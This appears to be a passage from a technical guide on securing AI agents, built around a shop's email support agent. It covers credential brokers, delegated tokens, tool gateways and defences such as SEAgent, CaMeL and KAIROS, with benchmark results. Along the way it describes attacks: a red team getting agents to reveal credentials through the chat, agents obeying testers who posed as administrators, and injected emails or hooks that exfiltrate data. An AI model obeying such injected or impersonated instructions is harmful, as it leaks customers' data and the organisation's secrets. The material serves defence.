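NemoClaw supports most of these finer checks, yet researchers got API keys and other sensitive data out of it through approved services such as GitHub and npm, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA NemoClaw Research Highlights AI Sandbox Exfiltration Risks*. They used trusted tools and did not need a conventional software flaw. An agent with access to a service that lets people publish content could probably always use it to send data out.

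### Why environment variables are unsafe

An agent that can read credentials could send them to any permitted destination that can carry data out. Ordinary software often receives credentials through environment variables, which are named values the operating system gives a program when it starts. Developers prefer this to writing a password into the code or a file, where it might end up in a backup or a public repository.

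Storing credentials in environment variables rests on the assumption that every program in the environment belongs to the organisation and does only what its developers wrote. This assumption fails when an agent can run commands. Programs usually pass their environment variables to the programs they start, and a single standard command displays them all. An attacker who influences the agent therefore needs no special access to read the credentials.

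Deleting environment variables that hold credentials helps, but command-line tools also save credentials in predictable places on disk. Claude Code lets administrators remove chosen variables and block access to chosen files. It has no built-in list of credentials, so it protects only the ones administrators specify.

### Credential brokers

A secrets manager stores credentials centrally and releases them to approved programs. This improves on scattering passwords across files, but the agent can still leak any credential released into its environment. A broker avoids this by using the credential on the agent's behalf.

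Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a broker for agents that run in a sandbox on a developer's computer. The real key normally stays in the computer's password store, and the sandbox contains only a placeholder, which would be useless if the agent leaked it. When a program in the sandbox sends a request, a proxy outside the sandbox checks whether the destination may receive the key. If so, the proxy adds the real key and forwards the request over an encrypted connection.

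In Claude Code, an administrator can name the hosts that may receive a particular credential. Without such a list, the proxy will insert the real credential into requests to any domain on the allowlist, so an agent could leak it by sending the placeholder to the wrong permitted service.

A broker can also be a tool that runs outside the sandbox. For instance, the agent can ask the tool to fetch a file from a code repository, and the tool adds the password and sends the request. Anthropic points out that this avoids decrypting traffic, though someone has to write the tool.

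Brokers have some awkward limits:

- A service may repeat the key in its reply, for example in an error message. For some credentials, Docker's proxy searches replies and masks the key, but it can miss one that the service has split across several fields. Masking can also make the reply unreadable to the program.
- Amazon's cloud service expects a signature calculated from the request and the secret key, so the proxy has to sign the request again after inserting the real key. Claude Code can do this for ordinary requests but not for some others, such as streaming uploads, which fail.
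- On a Linux machine without a password store, Docker keeps the credentials in a file that only file permissions protect.

A credential broker does not solve the confused-deputy problem. Pluto Security called the credential store in Claude Managed Agents the platform's strongest security property because the secrets never enter the sandbox. But a broker that holds a key to 40,000 customer records will attach it to a harmful request just as it would to a legitimate one, unless another control restricts the request.

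Several large companies now offer credential brokers, including Anthropic, Vercel, Cloudflare and LangChain, according to *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* by Infisical, which also sells one. NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* describes a reference design that introduces default-deny egress in its first phase and credential proxies in its second. That order seems reasonable for a company that cannot do both at once, since a firewall rule is usually quicker to add than a broker.

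### NVIDIA's red-team review

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, published on 30 July 2026, describes how such controls held up under attack. Over six months the company's AI Red Team assessed agents ranging from simple coding tools to assistants that run continuously. Employees used most of them through chat. When the team managed to exploit an agent, it typically found the same four failures:

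- **Anyone could use the agent.** This was the most common failure. Several agents held individual employees' credentials but answered any authorised user of the internal network.
- **The agent's tools could run arbitrary code.** Removing the command line did not always solve this, because an agent could write to a file that another program later executed.
- **Nothing limited outgoing connections.** Attackers could send data out or connect directly to the machine where the agent ran.
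- **Secrets were readable.** The team found them in code repositories, settings files, command histories and environment variables.

Restricting egress left the team without a direct connection to the machine, so it had to do everything through the agent. It had to keep the agent following the team's instructions, get past filters on the agent's output and start new sessions when the agent began to refuse. NVIDIA reports that this slowed the attacks and made them less reliable.

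Even so, the team often obtained credentials through the chat. It gave the agent a series of ordinary-looking tasks that produced errors, and gradually led it to conclude that the credentials were the cause. The agent then displayed them in its answers. Egress rules could not stop this, because the agent was supposed to answer through the chat. The leak was possible only because the agent could read the credentials.

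Model-based checks did badly too. Agents regularly complied when the testers claimed to be administrators or to be debugging. Reviewing models tended to accept software package installations, which are routine in programming, even though a malicious package can run its own code while being installed.

NVIDIA recommends eight controls, in rough order of importance:

1. Let only specific, authenticated users interact with the agent.
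2. Run commands only in a hardened sandbox that cannot change its own configuration.
3. Deny outgoing connections by default, at every boundary the agent touches.
4. Keep secrets out of files and environment variables, and where possible use a broker that issues short-lived tokens.
5. Install packages only from validated sources.
6. Give the agent only the tools its job requires.
7. Limit its persistent storage, and never let it write where another program will execute the result.
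8. Use recent, highly capable models, particularly as reviewers.

This order differs from the same team's January guidance, which required egress control, only recommended protecting secrets, and did not discuss who may use the agent. That guidance was mainly about coding agents, which usually serve one developer. A shared chat agent has many users, so who they are matters much more.

The review comes from one vendor's team, and its list of suitable sandboxes includes NVIDIA's own product, OpenShell. NVIDIA does not publish how many agents it tested, how many attacks it tried or how often they succeeded, so its statement that properly configured controls are "highly effective" can't be quantified. The ranking is the team's judgement. But the finding about shared access is consistent with Beede's tests of Slack agents.

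### The support agent's allowlist

NVIDIA's highest-ranked control is of little use to the shop because anyone can email its support agent, so the shop depends more on the other controls.

The shop sets up a second small server for the proxy and the broker. The cloud company's firewall blocks all outgoing connections from the harness's server except those to the second server. The database driver cannot use a web proxy, so the shop moves the database tool and the password there too. The harness now holds none of the three credentials.

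| Destination | Permitted requests | Where the credential is |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's model API | Send text to the model, from the shop's own account | Broker |
| Mail service | Read the support inbox and send from the support address | Broker |
| Customer database | Look up customers and orders, through the database tool | Database tool |
| Anything else | None | None |

The account rule for the provider's API prevents the kind of upload that worked against Cowork. The mail rule doesn't allow changes to the mailbox's settings, so an attacker cannot make the agent forward all future messages. Software updates need another route, which staff can open while installing them.

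Suppose the harness can download pictures linked in customers' emails so that the model can examine the broken glasses. A malicious email gets the agent to request a picture from the attacker's website, using a link that contains another customer's name and address. The website is not on the allowlist, so the proxy blocks and logs the request. The same rule blocks genuine pictures on outside websites, so customers who link to them will have to attach their photographs instead.

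Suppose the email asks the agent to include the last ten orders in its reply. The agent looks them up and sends the reply through the shop's mail service, from the correct account and by a permitted method, so the proxy forwards it. Restricting replies to the original sender would not help, because the attacker is the sender. Filtering for names and addresses would catch some of these messages, but also many ordinary replies about deliveries. The shop would do better to stop the database tool from returning other customers' orders.

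## Giving agents an identity and checking permissions

The database tool can withhold other customers' orders only if each lookup identifies the customer whose email the agent is answering. At present, lookups don't do this because they all use the same password. The shop needs authentication, which establishes who is making a request, and authorisation, which determines whether that party's request is allowed. An agent complicates both because a program makes the request, usually on a person's behalf.

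### Three ways for an agent to log in

The quickest way to connect an agent is to give it a person's login. An employee hands over a password, or runs the agent under their own account on a laptop. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two identity specialists at the US standards agency, calls this common but objects that the agent can do everything the employee can, and that the logs attribute its actions to the employee. If the agent deletes a customer's file, nobody can later prove whether the agent or the employee did it. This matters especially for payments and health records.

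A shared service account separates the agent from the staff, but not the agent's users from one another. The account needs enough access for every request anyone might make, which is how Beede could obtain other employees' data from the Slack agents described earlier. Its logs can also hide an attack. In a hypothetical example from ASD's ACSC, an attacker compromises a minor tool connected to a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action.

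Alternatively, the agent can have its own identity and act on behalf of a named user. This arrangement is called delegation.

| | Person's login | Shared service account | Own identity, acting for a named user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Everything that person can do | Enough for every possible request | Only what the user, the agent and the task all allow |
| Audit record of one lookup | "Maria read order 5521" | "Support agent read order 5521" | "Support agent, for customer 18213, ticket 904, read order 5521" |
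| Cutting off access | Maria may lose access too | The agent stops for everyone | Staff can end one task, one user's delegation or the whole agent |

Delegation takes more work to set up, since the shop needs a service that issues credentials and tools that can check them.

### Proving which program is running

Engineers call a running program a workload, and its identity a workload identity. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), treats an agent as a workload like any other and requires each agent to have exactly one identifier. SPIFFE, a widely used identifier format, combines an organisation's domain with a path that names the program.

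Anyone can copy a name, so the agent also needs proof that the name belongs to it. When the agent's program starts, an issuing service checks details such as the server it runs on and the software it contains. If these match the organisation's rules, the service gives the program a certificate linked to a private key. The certificate expires soon, and the service can repeat the checks before renewing it.

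An ordinary API key is much weaker evidence of an agent's identity, because anyone who obtains the key can use it and it often stays valid for months. Kasselman and colleagues call fixed API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity.

An agent with a certificate can use mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which each side proves that it holds the private key for its certificate. If traffic passes through a decrypting proxy, described in the previous section, the agent can't prove this to the service directly because its connection ends at the proxy. The agent can instead sign each request with its private key, so that the service can still verify the request.

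A certificate, like any valid login, does not show whether the task requires a particular request. OpenAI therefore treats a runtime credential as separate from authority to perform a task.

### A delegated request at the shop

Attackers can forge the sender's address on an email, so the shop should not use it to decide whose orders the agent may read. The harness now answers general questions without using the database, and replies to questions about an order with a link to the shop's website.

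The sign-in uses OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for someone without receiving their password. For the customer with the broken glasses, the request then proceeds as follows:

1. The customer signs in, selects order 5521 and agrees that the support agent may look at it. The shop's authorisation server, the service that issues tokens, sends the harness a one-time code through the customer's browser.
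2. The harness proves its identity with its certificate and redeems the code for a token that represents the customer.
3. The harness sends that token back to the authorisation server and asks for a narrower one, naming the database tool and order 5521. This is a token exchange, which a standard called RFC 8693 defines. The server checks that the order belongs to the customer and that the support agent may read orders, then issues a token valid for five minutes.
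4. The harness attaches the new token to its request to the database tool. It never includes the token in the text it sends to the model, so a prompt injection cannot make the model reveal it.
5. The database tool checks the token, compares it with the request and looks up the order using its own database password.

The token is a short block of data with a digital signature. Its main fields might look like this:

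| Field | Value in this example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | The shop's authorisation server | Who issued the token |
| `sub` | Customer 18213 | The person the agent is acting for |
| `client_id` | Support agent | The program making the request |
| `aud` | Customer database tool | The only service that should accept the token |
| `scope` | `orders:read` | The kind of action it permits |
| `authorization_details` | Order 5521, ticket 904 | The particular task |
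| `exp` | 10:05 | When it expires |
| `jti` | A unique number | A reference for logs and for detecting reuse |

Kasselman and colleagues identify the agent in a token's `client_id` field and the user in its `sub` field, and require the service that receives the token to consider both. RFC 8693 also defines an optional `act` field, which identifies the acting party and can record a chain of acting parties when one agent passes work to another.

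The checks in steps 3 and 5 examine different things. In step 3, the authorisation server approves a token before the agent has used it. In step 5, the database tool checks the actual request, which the model may have altered after reading a malicious sentence. If the request is for order 5522 and the token doesn't cover that order, the tool refuses it.

Suppose the database tool then needs the courier's tracking service. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that the tool exchange the token it received for a new one instead of forwarding it. If it forwarded the original, anyone who found that token in the courier's logs could try to use it at the shop. Within a service made of several smaller programs, they recommend a transaction token, which is valid for one transaction with fixed details, so a thief who copied the token for a £12 refund could not use it for a £1,200 one.

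These tokens reduce the damage from a compromised harness. An attacker who took it over could use the tokens of customers with open tickets, and of those who signed in later, but would not immediately gain access to all 40,000 records. The database tool now matters more, because it still has the full database password and an error in its comparison could expose every customer's records.

### Combining the user's, agent's and task's rights

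The checks in this example apply a general rule:

**effective permission = user's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ task's rights**

The symbol ∩ means intersection, so an action is allowed only if it appears in all three sets. The customer may read their own orders, change their address and cancel a delivery. The agent may read any customer's orders and send replies. The task covers reading order 5521. The only database action in all three sets is reading order 5521.

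Suppose the customer is the attacker, and the email tells the agent to include the shop's last ten orders in its reply. The agent's rights cover those orders but the customer's do not, so the database tool refuses the request and the attacker cannot use the agent's extra access.

The user's rights also matter inside a company. ASD's ACSC imagines a malicious employee who asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to write almost anywhere, so it deletes the logs even though the employee is not in the privileged IT group. The intersection rule would block the deletion because the employee could not have done it directly.

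When the user has broad access, only limiting the agent to the rights its task needs will help. For example, a shop manager might ask the agent to summarise a complaint that contains hidden instructions to export the customer list. The manager is allowed to export the list, and an agent that prepares reports may be too, but summarising one complaint does not require that right.

The rule can also block legitimate work if it is applied without exceptions. In Hardy's story of the compiler, the user had no right to overwrite the billing file, so the rule would have protected it. But the user presumably had no right to edit the compiler's usage statistics either, so the rule would also have stopped the compiler from recording them, which the company wanted it to do. Software has to keep work done for the user separate from work done for the organisation. At the shop, the agent should write its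 ticket records under its own identity and read orders under the customer's. A nightly count of late deliveries has no user, so only the agent's and task's rights apply.

The task's rights are the hardest to define. In a NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions at deployment. Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to translate a request in ordinary language into permissions, but they don't specify the method in their draft. If a model does this translation, the limit becomes partly a model-based check. The shop avoids the problem because the customer selects an order on a web page and ordinary software copies its number into the token. A general office assistant receives much vaguer requests, so its task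 limits will probably be looser.

### Roles, attributes and mandatory rules

One way for an organisation to write down these rights is role-based access control, which gives permissions to roles and assigns roles to people or programs. The shop could create a "support" role that can read orders, then give it to two employees and the agent. Roles are easy to review, but a plain role cannot limit access to the order in the current ticket, so the support role can read the orders of all 40,000 customers. NIST notes that broad roles have persisted for decades, partly because permissions accumulate.

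Attribute-based access control decides each request from facts about the requester, the resource, the action and the circumstances. The shop's rule might allow a lookup if the action is reading, the order belongs to the customer in the token and the ticket is open. The same rule works for every customer, but it depends on accurate data. If an order were filed under the wrong customer, the rule would let the wrong person see it.

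Under mandatory access control, an administrator sets rules that ordinary users and programs cannot change. Under the more familiar discretionary access control, the owner of a file decides who else can read it. Mandatory systems usually attach labels to data and programs. In military systems, for example, a person without clearance cannot read a secret document even if its author wants to share it. The system enforces these rules, so a manipulated agent cannot waive them.

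An organisation can combine these approaches. For example, it can use roles to decide who may use the agent, attributes to decide which records the agent may access, and a mandatory rule to stop personal data from leaving the company.

### Why a single check at start-up fails

Some software checks permissions when it starts and stores the result. The support agent would be approved to read customer records at startup, and that approval would cover every later lookup, including one that an attacker requested. The check happens before anyone knows which customer will write or which order the model will request.

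ASD's ACSC describes how this could go wrong with an agent that sorts support tickets and retrieves account information. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another company and grants it broad access at start-up without properly reviewing its privileges. An attacker later compromises the component. Because the agent still relies on stored permission decisions, the attacker can reach account-management functions that should require a new check each time, and then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

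People's access rights can also change while an agent is running. An employee may leave on Tuesday while an agent started on Monday is still working for them. Short-lived tokens limit how long the agent keeps that access, though a five-minute token could still work for up to five minutes after the employee loses theirs. The receiving service can instead check the token with the authorisation server on every request, which is slower but detects the change sooner.

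### SEAgent

Checking each request separately can miss a harmful sequence of requests. Reading a customer's address is normal, and so is sending an email, but the two together can leak the address. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a mandatory access control system that examines such sequences.

Before the agent starts work, SEAgent labels each tool by whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive that action is, and whether its results are private or come from an unverified source. During a task, SEAgent builds a graph of the information passing between users, agents, tools and databases, and checks it against a list of rules before each tool call. One rule blocks a moderately or highly sensitive write or execute action if unverified outside content came earlier in the chain. Another stops the agent from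 using the email tool after reading highly sensitive personal data.

Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on two published collections of attacks. On InjecAgent, attacks against an unprotected agent succeeded between 7% and 80% of the time, depending on the category. On AgentDojo, they succeeded 39.1% of the time overall. No attack in either collection succeeded against SEAgent. To measure how well the agent did ordinary work, the researchers used API-Bank and counted how many tool calls and arguments were correct.

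| API-Bank tasks, rewritten as single requests | Unprotected agent | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, one tool | 70.3% | 74.7% |
| Correct, two tools | 79.3% | 71.3% |
| Correct, three or more tools | 63.4% | 67.9% |
| Average time, one tool | 10.8 s | 9.0 s |
| Average time, two tools | 10.4 s | 11.2 s |
| Average time, three or more tools | 15.5 s | 12.8 s |

SEAgent wrongly blocked only two of these tasks. In both, the agent looked something up on Wikipedia, which the researchers had labelled as unverified, and then tried to record health data or book an appointment.

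The results were less favourable in longer conversations. SEAgent clears the agent's working text after each round and uses another model to select the earlier messages it still needs. With this memory system, average correctness was 68.3%, against 73.0% for the unprotected agent. On two-tool tasks, correctness fell from 74.4% to 50.0%. One-tool tasks took 5.8 seconds instead of 1.8. Ji and colleagues attribute much of the extra time to the short conversations in API-Bank, which leave little text for the memory system to save.

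The researchers also ran SEAgent with groups of agents on simulated travel and mortgage tasks. The share of goals achieved rose from 72.0% to 74.2% for travel and from 52.5% to 63.1% for mortgages. They did not enforce any security rules in these runs, so the figures don't measure how many legitimate tasks the rules would block. The rule checks took about 3 to 6 milliseconds on average, so speed is a poor reason to check only at start-up. The evidence on confused-deputy attacks between agents is a single worked case, in which SEAgent stopped a malicious search agent from getting a smart-lock agent to open a door.

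The perfect score against attacks calls for some caution because Ji and colleagues measured attacks and ordinary work on different collections. A rule that blocks sensitive actions after an agent reads outside content will stop many attacks, but it may also stop work that depends on that content. For example, the support agent reads a stranger's email before sending a reply, so the rule above would block every reply if the shop labelled sending email as moderately sensitive.

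SEAgent's rules can examine a tool's arguments, so the shop could write an exception for replies to the signed-in customer. But SEAgent labels a whole tool, not each record the tool returns, so it would treat the customer's own order and a stranger's order alike. It also allows any action that no rule covers. An administrator can have it ask the user about a suspicious sequence, but the user can then permanently allow that pattern, so the rule is not fully mandatory, despite the name.

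### AgentGuard

*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate server to decide whether an agent's tool calls are allowed. A developer adds about ten lines of code to the agent. This code sends each tool call to the server, along with the agent's identity, session, role and trust level, and enforces the server's decision. Administrators can write rules about the tool, its arguments, the destination and earlier calls in the session. The server can also send a call to a model for assessment or to a person for review. One server can manage many agents and keep their records together.

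Luo and colleagues report no attack tests, task success rates or delays. Their comparison with other systems covers only features, and they list protection for groups of agents as future work. AgentGuard has a published design and working code, but no evidence of how well it protects an agent.

Its position may also be a weakness, because an attacker who takes over the harness could probably skip the call to the server. The shop's database tool runs on another machine and would still check each token. But the database tool has no record of what the agent has read, which AgentGuard and SEAgent can take into account. A company with many agents might want both kinds of check. For the shop, whose main risk is one customer obtaining another's record, the check at the database tool should come first.

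### MCP authorisation

Many organisations will first encounter delegated access through MCP. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the specification dated 28 July, makes authorisation optional. Servers that an agent reaches over the web should follow the OAuth rules if they support authorisation. For servers that communicate directly with a program on the same computer, the specification has the program take credentials from its environment, which carries the risks described in the previous section.

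Under the OAuth rules, a client must name the MCP server it wants a token for and send the token with every request. The server must reject tokens intended for any other service. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from passing a client's token to another service. These rules should prevent a malicious calendar server from using its token to read someone's email, as long as the authorisation server supports tokens limited to one service.

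The rules are less strict about how much a token allows. If a request needs more permission, the server lists the missing scopes, and the client should ask for a new token that includes both the missing scopes and its previous ones. This avoids repeated sign-ins, but permissions can accumulate over a long session. A scope that allows reading files also does not specify which files. An organisation that wants one token per task has to arrange this itself.

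Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026) announced in June that an extension letting companies manage MCP access centrally was stable. An administrator approves a connection through the company's identity provider, the service that handles staff logins, so employees do not have to authorise each one separately. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* describes the first implementation, in which employees get access through their existing groups and roles. This should make it easier to control who can use a connection, but existing roles may give far more access than any one task requires.

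### Unfinished standards for agent identity

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues mostly combines existing standards. Its six authors work for companies that include Amazon's cloud business, Okta and OpenAI. According to the IETF's record, its working group on workload identity has since adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version. It is still not a standard, and organisations should expect details to change.

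NIST is at an earlier stage. In a February concept paper, it proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents, and asked for comments by 2 April. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a talk scheduled for 10 November. The project's page at NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which uses "SI" for super intelligence, lists the project as still soliciting comments. The centre has published a summary of the responses and plans to release more material during the project, but it has not yet published the practical guide.

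The shop does not have to wait for that guide, because OAuth, token exchange and short-lived certificates already exist. But NIST's initial project covers agents inside organisations and excludes external agents from untrusted sources, which the shop may also encounter. A customer could give their password to a personal AI assistant and let it sign in. The shop's authorisation server would then issue a token that names the customer, and the audit record would not show that the assistant had made the request.

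## Restricting tools and requiring approval

The token for order 5521 limits which record the agent can read, but the agent also uses a mail service that can send messages, delete them and change where future messages go. A manager who approves "connecting the agent to email" may be thinking only of reading and replying. OpenAI warns that approving a familiar service does not mean approving every action it offers.

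### Splitting a connector

An organisation can sort a service's actions into five levels and decide on each one separately:

| Level | In the mail service | The support agent's access |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Open messages | The current ticket only |
| Draft | Save a reply without sending it | Yes, in a queue for staff |
| Change | Move or delete messages | None |
| Send | Send a message to any address | Replies to the current ticket only |
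| Administer | Add forwarding rules or users | None |

The level of restriction on an action should depend on what the action does, not what it is called. Sharing a document with an outside address sends the document out of the organisation, even though it looks like a settings change. Similarly, a calendar invitation to a stranger sends them any text the agent puts in it.

A tool can also expose only some of the functions of the service behind it. The shop replaces the general mail tool with `reply_to_ticket`, which accepts only the text of a reply. Ordinary software fills in the address, using the sender's for general questions and the one on the customer's account for replies about an order. A malicious email may still influence the wording of the reply, but it can't change where the reply is sent.

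A registry and a gateway enforce these decisions. The registry lists each approved tool with its owner, its expected effect and the agents that may use it. The gateway is a program between the harness and the tools, which the shop runs on its second server. A request then goes through these steps:

1. The harness asks the gateway which tools the agent has, and passes their descriptions to the model.
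2. The model returns a request that names a tool and its arguments.
3. The gateway compares the request with the registry. It refuses an unknown tool, or a known one with an extra argument such as a second recipient.
4. If the registry requires approval, the gateway holds the request until a person decides.
5. Otherwise the gateway forwards the request, and the broker adds the credential.

Hiding a tool from the model is not enough to prevent its use, because the model can return any tool name, including one it has just read in an attacker's email. The gateway also needs to be the only route to the mail service, and the shop's firewall rule already ensures this. When an update adds an action to a connector, the gateway should block that action until the tool's owner has reviewed it.

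### Dangerous combinations

Tools that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes the best-known combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker who can write some of the content can get the agent to fetch the data and send it out. Ways to send data out are easy to overlook, since loading an image or showing the user a link can be enough. A single connector may provide all three elements. GitHub's MCP server, for example, could read both private code and public issues, which anyone can write, and could then publish the code in a proposed change.

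According to Willison, vendors have usually fixed such flaws in their own products by blocking the route through which data could leave. A company that combines tools from several vendors has to do this itself. Filters that look for malicious text are a poor substitute. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, reports that researchers from several organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, defeated 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. Attack success rates for most of those defences had originally been reported as near zero. Newer models are also vulnerable. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model resisted only 66% of attacks when attackers used all the attempts they were allowed.

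Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously; a person has to approve its actions, or the organisation needs another reliable check. Meta includes changes of state, which covers attacks that destroy data as well as those that steal it. Meta gives the example of an assistant that manages someone's inbox. The developer could let it read only trusted senders' messages (removing A), keep it in a test environment without real data (removing B), or let it send only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked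 the draft (restricting C).

Meta's diagram originally labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison objected that an agent with A and C can do harm without access to private data, because untrusted text can cause it to change something. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter, such as files in a tightly restricted sandbox. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

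Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection to the rule, but the organisation still has to judge which systems matter. A shop's public help page contains no secrets, yet an agent that can edit it could replace the support number with a fraudster's. An agent with B and C can also do harm through a simple mistake, and the inputs it trusts may not be safe. In Anthropic's phishing test, described earlier, the malicious prompt came from an employee.

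The support agent began with all three properties. It can't give up A, untrusted input, because its job is to answer emails from strangers. The shop has removed B, access to private data, for general questions, which the agent answers without the database. When a customer has signed in, the agent still has all three properties, because it reads an email, sees an order and sends a reply. Taken literally, Meta's rule would require a person to check each of these replies.

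The shop can reasonably make an exception, because the private data belongs to the customer who receives the reply. But the harness must start each ticket without text from earlier ones, or one customer's address could appear in the next customer's reply. Neither the exception nor Meta's rule protects against misleading replies. For example, a gift message stored with an order might tell the agent to add a fraudulent payment link.

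### Tracking where data came from

Giving up one of the three properties can make an agent much less useful. Information-flow defences instead leave the tools in place, track where data came from, and block a sensitive action if untrusted data would influence it. SEAgent, described in the previous section, labels whole tools, while CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, labels each value.

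CaMeL builds on an earlier proposal by Willison for using two models. A privileged model plans the work and can call tools, but never reads untrusted content. A quarantined model reads that content and has no tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

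1. The privileged model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, has the quarantined model find the address and sends the reminder to it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model returns an address. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
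4. Before sending, the interpreter applies a rule that the recipient must be trusted. If the address is unknown, it can ask the user to approve the message.

Suppose hidden text in the email tells the assistant to forward every invoice to a stranger and gives a false address for Bob. The forwarding instruction has no effect, because the program has no such step and the quarantined model can't call a tool. The false address could work against Willison's original design, since the quarantined model may well return it, but CaMeL's rule about recipients stops it. CaMeL also records who may read each value (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026), so a rule can prevent a confidential file from going to someone not allowed to see it.

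In 2025 CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, the collection of attacks also used to test SEAgent. Later tests support the security result but show that CaMeL prevents agents from completing many ordinary tasks. When *SecureClaw* (2026) re-ran CaMeL on AgentDojo, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) used newly written attacks, which succeeded 17.5% of the time against an unprotected agent and 2.5% with CaMeL. The agent completed 27.5% of its tasks with CaMeL and 90% with PromptArmor, another defence, which let 7.5% of attacks succeed.

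CaMeL also depends heavily on someone writing good rules. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model with the rules switched off, and none succeeded with them on.

Much of the difficulty comes from writing the program before seeing any data. The privileged model needs an exact description of the form of each tool's output, which someone has to write. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes this as a modest, one-time job. Other tasks can't be planned in advance. If a user asks the agent to follow the steps in a document, the privileged model can't list those steps without reading the document. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes this as a fundamental limitation of separating planning from untrusted data.

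CaMeL can also waste work, because it may run most of a plan before a rule blocks the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues' checker examines the whole plan before any tool runs. For example, a security team may require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan leaves out the approval, the checker finds the sequence of steps that would break the rule and sends a description of it to the privileged model, which can then correct the plan. The checker assumes that a loop may repeat any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

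Agents that write their own shell commands are harder to control. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted two defences to such commands. A gate based on CaMeL's main principle left the attack success rate roughly unchanged. One based on Progent, which limits an agent to the tool calls its task needs, reduced completed work by 64–75% on three of the four models measured. These results may not hold for the original systems.

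### KAIROS

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, October 2026) takes a different approach. Its system monitors file and network operations at the edge of a microVM, so it works on an unmodified agent and also covers scripts the agent writes. It treats actions as transactions, a database term for changes that the software can hold and then either apply or cancel.

Hempel and colleagues give the example of an online guide that tells a coding agent to add a hook, a command that runs whenever the agent commits its code. The hook may be malicious, but many projects use hooks, so refusing to add one would often block legitimate work. KAIROS writes the hook to a temporary copy of the project and lets the agent continue. When the agent commits its code, the hook runs and tries to send the user's private key to the attacker. KAIROS blocks that request and discards the hook, which is now clearly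 malicious.

KAIROS uses a written policy to decide most actions. It allows an action immediately if the destination, recipient or command came from a trusted source and the data is allowed to go there. It refuses anything a rule forbids and holds the rest for review by a second model or a person, neither of which can override a refusal. While KAIROS holds an outgoing request that would change something, the agent receives a stand-in reply. When the agent requests information, it needs the real answer, so the reviewer has to decide immediately.

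Hempel and colleagues compared several defences on AgentDojo, using GPT-4.1 as the agent:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Repeating the user's request after outside text | 44.6% | 87.6% | 63.7% |
| Injection detector | 9.5% | 40.1% | 24.0% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
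| KAIROS | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

When the researchers made KAIROS refuse every action it would otherwise have held, it stopped about as many attacks but completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. Holding those actions instead roughly doubled the share of ordinary tasks it completed. The reviewer's model calls increased token use on ordinary tasks by 17.7%.

In a harder test, another model rewrote each attack to get past the defence, and 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% against an unprotected agent. The successful attacks targeted tasks in which the user told the agent to follow a document. These tasks are also difficult for CaMeL. KAIROS completed 37.1% of open-ended tasks under attack, compared with a published figure of 55.5% for an unprotected agent.

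These figures come from simulated tool calls that an adapter passed from the benchmarks to KAIROS. Hempel and colleagues ran each configuration only once. KAIROS also recognises sensitive data by matching text, so it would probably have missed the encoded credentials in Anthropic's phishing test. A reviewer would have found that the user had asked the agent to send them.

The shop follows much the same steps for each reply, so it can use the main idea behind these systems without installing either. With the sign-in page and `reply_to_ticket`, the text of an email doesn't determine which record the agent reads or who receives it.

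### Deciding what needs approval

Suppose the shop adds a refund tool. The refund amount depends on the customer's statement that two glasses arrived broken. Tracking where that statement came from won't establish whether it is true, so someone has to judge it.

OpenAI suggests requiring approval or another explicit limit for changing live systems, moving sensitive data, and taking significant external or financial actions. Actions that are hard to reverse also need such controls, but searching past tickets or saving a draft does not.

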